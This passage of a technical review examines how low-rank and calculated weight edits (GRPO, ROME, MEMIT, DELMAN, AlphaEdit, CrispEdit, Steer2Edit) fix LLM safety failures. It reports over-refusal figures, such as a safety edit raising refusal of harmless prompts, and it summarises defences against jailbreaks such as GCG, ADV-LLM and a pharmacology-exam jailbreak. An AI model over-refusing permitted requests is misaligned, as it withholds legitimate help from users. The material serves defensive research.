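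With CAT, however, randomly chosen singular vectors raised utility to 76.4, almost as high, so most of the large gain did not come from choosing the right vectors. Nearly all of it seems to come from starting with the model's own singular vectors or from writing the edit in this form. The choice of vectors may help more with safety, since random vectors left attack success at 15.8%. But the published attack results for random vectors under CAT are identical in every column to those for the vectors with the largest singular values, which suggests a copying error. With ReFAT, the choice made a small difference. Attack success was 9.7% against 10.6%, and utility was 82.2 against 80.9.

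### Reinforcement learning and larger models

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers during training and rewards the good ones. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and gives each an advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

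Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that GRPO fails where safety training is most needed. If every answer in a group is unsafe, all the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about safety from that group. For a model that answers safely with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With eight answers and $p = 0.01$, that is under 8%. In their preliminary tests, about half the groups were entirely unsafe. Their method, Beacon, adds refusal fine-tuning on safe reference answers, which gives the model a target even when it never produces a safe answer. Beacon also drops the least informative samples and treats harmless prompts separately to limit over-refusal.

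Their comparison on Qwen3-8B uses rank-32 LoRA edits and the same four-part safety error:

| Training | Safety error (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.57 | 76.08 |
| DPO | 17.92 | 78.93 |
| GRPO | 15.52 | 78.07 |
| SFT and GRPO | 12.49 | 78.70 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own answers, from Lee and colleagues | 4.50 | 78.42 |
| Beacon, from Chen and colleagues | 1.88 | 80.64 |

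Plain GRPO did much worse than fine-tuning on good answers. Beacon without its reference answers had an error of 4.68%, about the same as fine-tuning alone, so the lowest error required both reinforcement learning and reference answers. Reinforcement learning is also slow. On Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO took 21.3 hours, while Lee and colleagues' own method took about three hours, including data generation. GRPO had a higher safety error (37.0% against 29.65%) but slightly better reasoning. For a single newly found failure, refusal fine-tuning is the sensible first attempt.

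Beacon had the lowest safety error at all five Qwen3 sizes that Chen and colleagues tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Mou and colleagues also tested models only up to 14 billion parameters, as did Xue and Mirzasoleiman, so these comparisons don't show how the methods behave on much larger models.

The reinforcement learning method in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) protects reasoning by using a projection to remove the part of each safety update that would, to first order, lower reasoning performance. The remaining loss in reasoning performance grows with the square of the learning rate. When safety and reasoning conflict strongly, the projection also removes much of the safety update.

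The right rank for reinforcement learning is less settled. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning there even at minimal rank, perhaps because rewards carry little information. However, in experiments on reasoning rather than safety, *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that GRPO with a high LoRA rank could collapse abruptly, and that larger batches alone did not prevent it. Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse. *Structure Over Scale* attributes the disagreement to a combination of batch size, training length and learning-rate schedule rather than a universal limit on rank. A team that uses reinforcement learning to train a safety edit has little reason to go above the rank of 32 that worked for Chen and colleagues.

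## Computing a low-rank edit directly from activations

To calculate an edit instead of training it, an editor runs prompts through the model, records its activations, chooses the output one layer should have produced, and solves for the weight change that produces it. Researchers developed this approach to correct facts, such as which city a landmark is in, and later adapted it to refusal.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

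In the feed-forward part of a layer, the gate and up matrices, together with a non-linear function, turn the incoming vector into a longer vector $k$. The down matrix $W$ then compresses $k$ into the output, $v = Wk$.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likens this to a lookup table. Each entry of $k$ belongs to one neuron. The neuron's first-stage weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its column of $W$ is a value that favours the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the output for an input $x$ as a weighted sum, shown here without its constant terms:

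$$\text{output} = \sum_i \phi(xW_K)_i\, w_i$$

Here $(xW_K)_i$ measures how well $x$ matches key $i$, $\phi$ is the non-linear function and $w_i$ is the value.

Editing methods apply the same idea to whole vectors instead of single neurons. The key is the whole vector $k$, and the value is the output $v = Wk$. To change the output for $k$, the method picks a new value $v^*$ and looks for an edit $\Delta W$ with $(W + \Delta W)k = v^*$. The edit must therefore satisfy $\Delta W k = r$, where $r = v^* - Wk$ is the residual (in this section $r$ is a vector, not the rank). Infinitely many edits satisfy this equation, because it fixes the effect on only one input direction. A good method picks the one that least changes the outputs for the other keys the model relies on.

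### How ROME and MEMIT edit facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing). To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, for example, ROME takes the key vector from the last token of the subject's name, "Space Needle". The key depends on the preceding text, so ROME averages it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens.

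To find the value, ROME keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris". A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the landmark as the same kind of thing. Finally, ROME solves for the weight change, which needs no training.

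Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They ran a factual prompt normally, ran it again with noise added to the subject, and then restored one internal vector at a time in the noisy run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last subject token, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs, which is why ROME edits a feed-forward layer in the middle of the model.

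They then tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The new fact became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, where the model's answers should not have changed, it still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

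MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), solves for thousands of facts together and spreads each residual over several layers. After 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts and 89.7% of their paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row reduced that accuracy to 0.9%.

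### The exact edit and the soft edit

The weight change comes from a least-squares problem. Let $K_0$ be a matrix whose columns are the retain set's keys, and let $C = K_0K_0^\top$, the sum of each key's outer product with itself. An edit changes the outputs for these keys by $\Delta W K_0$. The sum of the squared changes, here called the damage, is

$$\|\Delta W K_0\|_F^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top)$$

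The exact edit, which ROME uses, minimises the damage subject to $\Delta W k = r$. Each row $d$ of $\Delta W$ is a separate problem: minimise $dCd^\top$ subject to $dk = r_i$. At the minimum, $dC$ must be a multiple of $k^\top$, so $d = \mu k^\top C^{-1}$ for some number $\mu$. The constraint then gives $\mu = r_i/(k^\top C^{-1}k)$. Stacking the rows gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}, \qquad \text{damage} = \frac{\|r\|^2}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

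This is one column times one row, so its rank is 1.

As an example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has a key $k = (1, 1)$ and a residual $r = (0, 2)$. The retain set has two keys, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. Then $k^\top C^{-1} = (1/9,\ 1)$ and $k^\top C^{-1}k = 10/9$. The first row of the edit is zero and the second is $(0.2,\ 1.8)$. The edit adds $0.2 + 1.8 = 2$ to the second output at the key, as required. It changes that output by 0.6 and 1.8 at the retain keys, so the damage is $0.6^2 + 1.8^2 = 3.6$.

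If we ignored $C$ and chose the smallest matrix, its second row would be (1, 1). That also adds 2 at the key, but the damage is 9 + 1 = 10. The exact edit does less damage because it puts most of the change on the second input, which is less active on the retain set.

The soft edit, which MEMIT uses, allows some shortfall at the key in exchange for less damage. For a single key it minimises

$$\|\Delta W k - r\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top)$$

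Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta W(kk^\top + C) = rk^\top$, and therefore

$$\Delta W = r\,k^\top(kk^\top + C)^{-1}$$

The soft edit equals the exact edit multiplied by $s/(1+s)$, where $s = k^\top C^{-1}k$. In the example, $s = 10/9$ and the factor is $10/19$, so the edit produces a change of $20/19$ instead of the required $2$.

| Edit | Second row | Change at the key | Damage | Frobenius norm |
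|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring $C$ | (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 1.41 |
| Exact | (0.2, 1.8) | 2 | 3.6 | 1.81 |
| Soft | (0.11, 0.95) | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The exact edit has a larger norm than the one that ignores $C$ but does about a third as much damage, so an edit's norm alone is a poor predictor of its side effects.

Multiplying $C$ by ten leaves the exact edit unchanged but cuts the soft edit's delivery to 0.2. MEMIT sets $C$ to $\lambda$ times the average outer product of the retain keys, with $\lambda$ typically 15,000. The average of $s$ over the retain keys is then the number of entries in a key divided by $\lambda$. For GPT-2 XL, whose keys have 6,400 entries, that is about 0.43, so a key typical of ordinary text would get only about 30% of its residual. A key that points in directions that are rare among the retain keys gets more.

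In practice the two edits can perform almost identically. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) compared them on 1,000 single facts, editing one layer each time. The overall scores barely differed on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B the exact edit did better on paraphrases (96.7% against 91.7%) and the soft edit did better on neighbouring facts (82.8% against 80.8%), as the formulas would suggest. These scores only require the new fact to become more probable than the old one, so an edit can score well even if it delivers only part of the intended change.

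*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that both edits are special cases of a single objective with one weight on the new pairs and another on the retained ones. An infinite weight on the new pairs gives the exact edit, and an infinite weight on the retained pairs confines the edit to their null space.

The formulas also need enough retain keys to make $C$ invertible. The retain set must contain at least as many linearly independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT-2 XL. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) estimates $C$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Wikipedia is a reasonable retain set for editing facts, but for a safety edit it leaves out much of what should stay the same, such as conversation, code and harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

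### When the target is a behaviour

A fact has a named subject, which identifies the token to take the key from, but a harmful request may have no such token. In the pharmacology-exam jailbreak, the poison's name also appears in legitimate questions and the exam wording is harmless by itself, so the model should refuse only when the two are combined. *CounterMoral* (2026), which applies ROME to moral judgements, takes the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action. That works for a short statement about one act, but a jailbreak's meaning can extend over several paragraphs.

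Refusal also has no single correct output. An editor can search for a vector that makes one fixed refusal sentence likely, copy activations from a request the model already refuses, or use the average difference in activations between refusing and complying.

The choice of layer is harder to justify. Causal tracing located where information about a named subject enters a one-line factual answer. To refuse, a model has to detect the harm, connect it to the user's request and begin its answer accordingly, and these steps may occur in different layers and at different tokens. Meng and colleagues did not extend their finding even to logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Yet *CounterMoral* skips causal tracing and uses its software's default layer. A successful edit wouldn't show where refusal is located, because changing any step that leads to an answer can change the answer.

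### Harmful words as keys

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, keep MEMIT's equations and attach a refusal to individual harmful words. Their method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase most likely to trigger a harmful answer in each of 200 requests from HarmBench.
2. GPT-4 writes five sentences containing that word.
3. The average input to the down matrix at that word, over the five sentences, becomes the key.
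4. Up to 25 steps of gradient descent find a value that makes "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" a likely reply to the request. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answer to "What is [the word]?"
5. The soft formula gives one edit for all the keys together, spread over layers 7 and 8.

Wang and colleagues took their choice of the two layers from MEMIT's work on facts. They state the problem with an exact constraint but solve it with the soft formula, so the edited layers will generally fall short of the chosen values. With up to 200 keys, the edit to each matrix can have rank up to 200, which is low compared with the possible 4,096 but far above the ranks of 1 to 32 in the trained edits described earlier.

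They compared DELMAN with a LoRA edit trained on the same 200 requests:

| Model | Defence | Average attack success (%) | MT-Bench (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 82.1 | 6.77 |
| | LoRA | 23.2 | 5.64 |
| | DELMAN | 6.7 | 6.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 23.2 | 6.89 |
| | LoRA | 8.6 | 6.90 |
| | DELMAN | 0.1 | 6.31 |

DELMAN stopped more attacks than LoRA on both models. On Llama-2 it also lowered the conversation score by 0.58, while LoRA left it unchanged. One of the four test sets was the 200 requests used to make the edit, so the large reductions in successful attacks on the other three are better evidence that the edit generalises.

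The LoRA baseline was probably weak. It was trained for one pass (25 steps) over 200 examples, with no harmless requests and a learning rate at least 20 times higher than in the LoRA experiments of Mou and colleagues or Xue and Mirzasoleiman. Wang and colleagues trained it on a different GPT-4 answer for each request because, they argue, training on a single refusal sentence would inevitably make the model say nothing else. Mixing in harmless examples is the usual way to prevent that, and *Before Retrieval Begins* did so with only eight refusals.

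An edit for one category of harm often reduced others as well. On Llama-2, an edit for chemical and biological requests also lowered attack success for misinformation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overlap among the keys, since harmful words from different categories produce similar vectors. The overlap lets a small edit cover many harms, but also makes it hard to limit the edit to one category. Their utility tests cover general tasks such as summarisation and mathematics, but not harmless requests that contain the edited words. Only the penalty on "What is [the word]?" protects such requests, and those from a pharmacology student, for example, are usually longer than that.

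### English activations as the target

When a model already refuses a request in one language, the editor can copy that behaviour instead of searching for a target value. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* copies from English. It first finds the safety neurons in the gate and up matrices by looking for neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. For each harmful prompt in another language, the target is the activation of the English safety neurons on the English version of the prompt.

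Simply amplifying the English safety neurons helps less in languages whose own safety neurons are mostly different ones. The method therefore solves for a change in direction as well as strength. Let the columns of $K_h$ be the layer's inputs on harmful prompts in the other languages, $K_s$ its inputs on harmless prompts, and $R$ the residuals. The edit minimises

$$\|\Delta W K_h - R\|_F^2 + \gamma\|\Delta W K_s\|_F^2 + \lambda\|\Delta W\|_F^2$$

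subject to a limit on its rank. Without that limit, the answer is the soft edit for many keys, with $C = \gamma K_sK_s^\top + \lambda I$. To lower the rank, the method multiplies the solution by a square root of $K_hK_h^\top + C$, keeps the largest singular values and reverses the multiplication. This drops the parts that matter least to the objective. Truncating the edit directly could drop a small part that acts on a heavily used input. The calculation ignores the non-linear function that follows the matrix, so even a perfect solution would only approximate the English activations.

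The tests use 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages, including English, on seven models. The comparison method is MPO, which trains the model to match its English safety behaviour in other languages. Pooling the published counts over all eight languages gives these attack success rates (%):

| Model | Before | Calculated edit | MPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
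| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

On both Llama models, the calculated edit did better than training, but it did worse on all five Qwen models. Using the two methods together worked best on every model, so they seem to fix partly different failures.

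Pooling the rates hides large differences between languages. After the calculated edit, Qwen2.5-7B gave 3 unsafe answers in English and 60 in Bengali. Unsafe answers in Hebrew rose slightly on both Llama models, from 109 to 115 on the smaller one and from 39 to 46 on the larger. The same translation model produced the prompts for both the edit and the test, so results could be worse on requests written by native speakers.

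Scores on multilingual mathematics and general knowledge stayed within a point of their starting values on four of the seven models. The largest loss was 2.5 points in mathematics on the smallest Qwen model. Much of this stability came from the harmless prompts. When the researchers left out the term that protects them on Llama-3.2-1B, attack success hardly changed, but the mathematics score was 11.0, compared with 18.4 with the term included. Rank made little difference on that model, with attack success of 15.4% at rank 4 and 16.2% at rank 512.

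### A refusal direction spread over many components

Both of these methods choose in advance which matrices to edit. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead scores every attention head and feed-forward neuron and edits those that matter most for refusal. For each layer, it computes one refusal direction $v$ for the attention output and another for the feed-forward output. Each direction is the average output over the model's refusals of harmful requests minus the average over helpful answers to harmless ones.

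A component with output weights $W_i$ and average input $\mu_i$ then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its average output and the refusal direction:

$$g_i = \cos(v,\ W_i\mu_i)$$

A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards refusal, and a negative one that it pushes away. The edit to each component has rank 1:

$$\Delta W_i = m_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^\top, \qquad m_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \tau,\ 0)}{c}$$

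Here $\hat v$ and $\hat k_i$ are $v$ and $W_i^\top v$ scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ and $c$ are constants the user sets. With $\tau = 0.16$ and $c = 0.04$, a head that scores 0.3 gets a strength of 3.5, one that scores −0.3 gets −3.5, and one that scores 0.1 is not edited. The column and row point the same way as in Han and Takahashi's edit, but each component has its own strength. Unlike ROME's equation, this one has no target output or retain set. It limits side effects only by leaving most components unedited and penalising large strengths.

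Sun and colleagues attacked the models with GCG, which uses gradients to search for adversarial text, and with the stronger ADV-LLM, which trains a language model to write such text. They measured ability as average accuracy on commonsense, programming and school mathematics questions.

| Model | Attacks refused, before and after (%) | Ability, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
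| Llama-2-70B | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |

The Qwen model lost almost nothing, but the larger Llama model's mathematics score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%, a drop few operators would accept in a routine patch. The search ranked settings by safety alone, so more cautious settings might have reduced the loss. On Llama-2-7B, over-refusal on a hard set of harmless prompts rose from 60.1% to 66.4%. When Sun and colleagues instead added the refusal direction to the activations at run time, over-refusal was similar at 65.8%, but the model refused only 60.5% of attacks.

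The safety edits fell mostly on a small number of attention heads in later layers. Editing attention alone gave most of the gain, much more than editing feed-forward neurons alone. This comparison is a causal test, so it is better evidence than the scores. But Steer2Edit only edits weights that write a layer's output, which excludes the gate and up matrices that the multilingual edit changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal by training only the up matrices in middle layers. Late attention heads may be the best place for this kind of edit, but other parts of the model may also control refusal.

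### A factual editor adapted to refusal

Sun and colleagues also adapted AlphaEdit, a factual editor that confines its changes to the retain set's null space. The edit barely changed how often Llama-2-7B refused attacks, with the rate rising from 49.9% to 50.3%. They conclude that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour, and that editing one feed-forward layer can't change a behaviour spread across many.

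The test was not fair enough to support either conclusion. Factual editors normally search for a value that makes the model produce the desired text. The adapted version instead copied one layer's outputs from refusal texts, and nothing ensures that reproducing those outputs on a harmful prompt would cause a refusal. It also edited only one layer, a third of the way through the model, while Steer2Edit could edit every layer and had its settings tuned by a two-stage search. Sun and colleagues report no results without the null-space constraint, so something else may have caused the failure.

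DELMAN is evidence against the second conclusion. It greatly reduced the success of attacks on the same Llama-2 model by editing feed-forward matrices in layers 7 and 8, close to the layer used for AlphaEdit. The two studies used different measures and only some of the same attacks, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, early feed-forward layers can evidently affect refusal when the editor optimises the value for refusal. A fairer test would give AlphaEdit an optimised value and a choice of layers, tune it as thoroughly as Steer2Edit, and run it with and without the constraint. The existing result does show that an editor built for facts may have no effect on refusal if a team changes only its inputs.

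### Choosing between calculation and training

Calculating an edit is most attractive when a team has examples of a failure but no good answers to train on. DELMAN needs one refusal sentence, and Steer2Edit uses the model's own responses. Calculation may also need fewer examples than training, but the evidence is weak. Sun and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA edit trained on their small set of refusals had a negligible effect, but Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusal at the same rank with more training, and *Before Retrieval Begins* trained its edit on just 160 examples. Methods like ROME and MEMIT also need the large sample of retain keys, although a team can compute $C$ once per layer and reuse it until the base model changes.

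The time saved is modest. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* reports that 10,000 MEMIT edits take about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model, or roughly 3.2 and 1.3 seconds per edit. Most of the computation in such methods usually goes into searching for values, which still uses gradient descent. At those rates, 200 edits would take between 4 and 11 minutes, compared with 20 to 75 minutes for the training runs in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. The difference could matter during an incident, but for a planned release, testing will probably take longer than either.

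The choice between calculating an edit and training one should usually depend on how broad the behaviour is. A failure tied to a particular word, or one that the model already avoids in English, provides a clear key or target for the calculation, but the pharmacology-exam jailbreak provides neither. For that jailbreak, training on complete requests, both harmful and harmless, is the better first choice because it lets the edit depend on the whole context. A calculated edit could still be a useful addition, as it was to MPO.

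A calculated edit is easier to audit. With the base weights, prompts, keys, values, $C$ and the settings on file, someone else can recompute $\Delta W$ and check that it matches the released file. For an exact edit, the formula also gives the damage before anyone runs the edited model. The formula covers only the output of the edited matrix, though, so an auditor still has to run the model to find out how the later layers respond. Batches are less transparent because each key affects the terms for all the others through the matrix inverse. Removing one request properly means solving again without it.

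## Limiting an edit's effect on other behaviour

The exact and soft edits are chosen to keep side effects small. A stricter approach rules out some weight changes altogether. AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave a layer's output on the retain set unchanged. CrispEdit allows only those that barely affect the model's loss on the retain set, and OGPSA corrects each training step so that, to first order, it doesn't raise that loss. Researchers have tested AlphaEdit and CrispEdit on editing facts, and OGPSA on safety training.

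### Null-space projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the same matrix as ROME and MEMIT, $C = K_0K_0^\top$. Its eigenvectors are input directions at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the retain keys' squared activations along one of them. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no retain key uses. With those unused directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection is

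$$P = \hat U\hat U^\top, \qquad \Delta W' = \Delta W P$$

Multiplying a retain key by $P$ gives zero, so the projected edit $\Delta W'$ adds nothing to the layer's output for that key, however large the edit is.

Suppose the second input coordinate is always zero in the retain set, so $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 0. Then $P$ is diagonal with entries 0 and 1. With the earlier key $(1, 1)$ and residual $(0, 2)$, the edit's second row becomes $(0, 2)$. The edit still adds 2 to the second output at the key, and it doesn't change the output for the input $(1, 0)$.

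AlphaEdit also penalises the size of the edit. For a single key the solution is

$$\Delta W' = \frac{r\,(Pk)^\top}{\|Pk\|^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the row $(0, 2)$. The formula that Fang and colleagues publish has $\lambda = 1$, which would halve the row to $(0, 1)$ and deliver only half the residual.

The method needs only a modest amount of data. Fang and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, which takes only forward passes through the model. They compute $P$ once and reuse it for every later edit. On Llama-3-8B, 100 edits took 223 seconds with the projection, about the same as with MEMIT. Multiplying by $P$ can't raise an edit's rank, so a team could also train a LoRA edit under this constraint by using $AP$ in place of $A$.

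Projection works badly when the key lies mostly in directions that the retain set uses. If the key were $(1, 0.1)$, projection would leave only the 0.1. Delivering the full residual would then take a second row of $(0, 20)$, which would greatly affect any other input that uses the second direction. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit would stay small but deliver only 1% of the residual. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) identifies this overlap as a limit on AlphaEdit's success with facts. The overlap could be worse for refusals, because harmful requests often resemble harmless ones. The pharmacology-exam jailbreak probably produces much the same keys as a real student's question, so if the retain set protects answers to the student, little of the jailbreak's key may remain after projection.

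### The cut-off

Real activations rarely leave an exact null space. A feed-forward key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, and 100,000 keys from varied text will differ at least slightly in every direction, so no eigenvalue of $C$ is exactly zero. $C$ is then invertible, as ROME's formula requires, but it has no exact null space for AlphaEdit to use.

Fang and colleagues deal with this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. A higher cut-off strengthens the edit by giving it more directions to use, but also lets it disturb retain keys that have small components in those directions. The appropriate cut-off also depends on how the software scales $C$, because summing over 100,000 keys instead of averaging makes every eigenvalue 100,000 times larger. A record of the edit should therefore include both the cut-off and the scaling.

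When the null space is only approximate, projection is no longer the least damaging choice for a single edit. In the earlier example, where $C$ had entries 9 and 1, a cut-off above 1 would treat the second direction as part of the null space and produce the row $(0, 2)$. This row does damage of 4, compared with 3.6 for the exact edit. No projection that delivers the full residual can do less damage than the exact edit.

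*BetaEdit* (2026) measured how far the outputs on retain keys drifted as factual edits to Llama-3-8B accumulated. AlphaEdit's drift grew with the number of edits and often exceeded MEMIT's. The damage from an edit confined to the approximate null space is at most the edit's squared Frobenius norm times the cut-off used to define that space, so the protection can fail if the weights keep growing over a long sequence of edits.

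AlphaEdit still did much better than MEMIT in Fang and colleagues' own tests, so some part of it helps. *FisherEdit* (2026) treats the projection, the strength of the penalty and the cut-off as separate possible causes of the improvement, so a team that copies only the projection may not get the same results.

After edits inserted 2,000 false facts in batches of 100, Llama-3-8B assigned the new fact a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it assigned the true answer the higher probability in 67.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT, down from 89.5% before editing. Fang and colleagues' theorem covers the sampled keys, and many neighbouring facts evidently fell outside it.

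Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures on Llama-3-8B, but results on other models varied. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded, and the score on neighbouring facts fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. On Gemma-2-2B, 45.3% of edits succeeded, and the neighbouring-fact score fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. They suspect a normalisation step that Gemma applies after the feed-forward part, which rescales whatever the edit adds. That could explain why the new facts failed to appear, but it explains the side effects less well, because if an edit doesn't change the feed-forward output for a neighbouring fact, normalisation won't change it either.

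### Curvature projection

AlphaEdit can also block harmless changes, because a layer's output can shift without affecting the model's final predictions if later layers are insensitive to the difference. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore constrains the predictions instead. It defines capability loss as the model's average loss on the retain set and lets the edit move the weights only in directions where this loss is nearly flat.

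A small weight change $\delta$, written as one long vector, alters the loss through its slope and its curvature. At the end of a fully converged training run the slope is zero, but developers rarely train language models that far. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure the change with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the slope's contribution. The rest is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

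For retain example $i$, $J_i$ gives the effect of each weight on the model's output scores, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss as a function of those scores. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton approximation to the full matrix of second derivatives. It leaves out the curvature of the network itself, so it is easier to estimate and has no negative eigenvalues.

Ikram and colleagues prove that the edit directions AlphaEdit permits are a subset of those their own method permits. Suppose an edit to one layer satisfies $\Delta W k = 0$ for every retain key. The layer's output on the retain set is then unchanged, so the output scores don't change either, and $J_i\delta = 0$ for every example. Every term of $G\delta$ contains $J_i\delta$, so $G\delta = 0$. The converse fails because $G\delta$ can be zero even when the layer's output changes.

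CrispEdit's extra freedom comes with a weaker guarantee. A change of any size in AlphaEdit's exact null space leaves the layer's outputs for the retain keys unchanged, whereas CrispEdit relies on $G$, which describes the loss only near the starting weights. The proof that CrispEdit's null space contains AlphaEdit's also assumes that both are exact. In practice both methods use cut-offs, so AlphaEdit's approximate space may not lie inside CrispEdit's.

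$G$ is too large to store, since it has a row and a column for every weight. CrispEdit approximates each layer's part of it with two smaller matrices. One, like $C$, averages the outer products of the layer's inputs, and the other does the same for the loss gradients at the layer's output. When an edit is written in the basis of these matrices' eigenvectors, each entry connects one input direction to one output direction, and its curvature is the product of the two directions' eigenvalues. CrispEdit blocks entries in order of curvature, highest first, until the blocked entries account for a chosen share $\gamma$ of the total curvature.

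Suppose the input eigenvalues are 9 and 1, as before, and the output eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, because the second output hardly affects the loss. The four entries have curvatures of 9 and 1 in the first row and 0.09 and 0.01 in the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$, CrispEdit blocks the first row and leaves the second free. It would allow $(1, 1)$ as the second row, which changes the layer's output for both retain keys, because the change should hardly affect the predictions.

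Ikram and colleagues compute the two matrices for five layers from Wikipedia text, then fine-tune those layers' down matrices on the new facts, removing the blocked entries from each gradient. These edits are projected but not low-rank. Blocking entries can even raise the rank. For example, setting one entry to zero in the rank-1 matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ gives a rank-2 matrix. A team that wanted a small patch would have to compress the finished edit, which could put some of the change back into blocked directions.

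### CrispEdit on 3,000 facts

Ikram and colleagues edited LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with 3,000 facts from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. The edited model wrote free-form answers, both with and without an instruction to answer placed before the question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. This is a harder test than the one Fang and colleagues used on the false facts, which compared the probabilities of two answers.

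| Method | Edit success with context (%) | Edit success without context (%) | GSM8K | ARC-C | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 2.9 | 73.5 | 58.0 | 69.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 | 40.5 | 47.7 |
| Fine-tuning without projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 50.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 | 55.0 | 67.9 |
| CrispEdit, in batches of 100 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 52.0 | 70.2 |

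ARC-C is a set of difficult school science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The GSM8K mathematics score stayed at about its starting level with CrispEdit but fell 28 points with AlphaEdit. However, the two methods differed in more than their projections, since CrispEdit received all the facts at once and AlphaEdit received them in sequence. CrispEdit's version for successive batches is therefore the fairer comparison. It preserved ability almost as well as the all-at-once version, and its edit success matched AlphaEdit's when the prompt included the instruction and was much higher when it didn't.

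The clearest evidence for the projection comes from fine-tuning without it, where the model lost 23.5 points on GSM8K and 24.3 on IFEval. The model also did worse on the edited facts than with the projection, partly because it often repeated the right answer over and over, which the judge counted as wrong.

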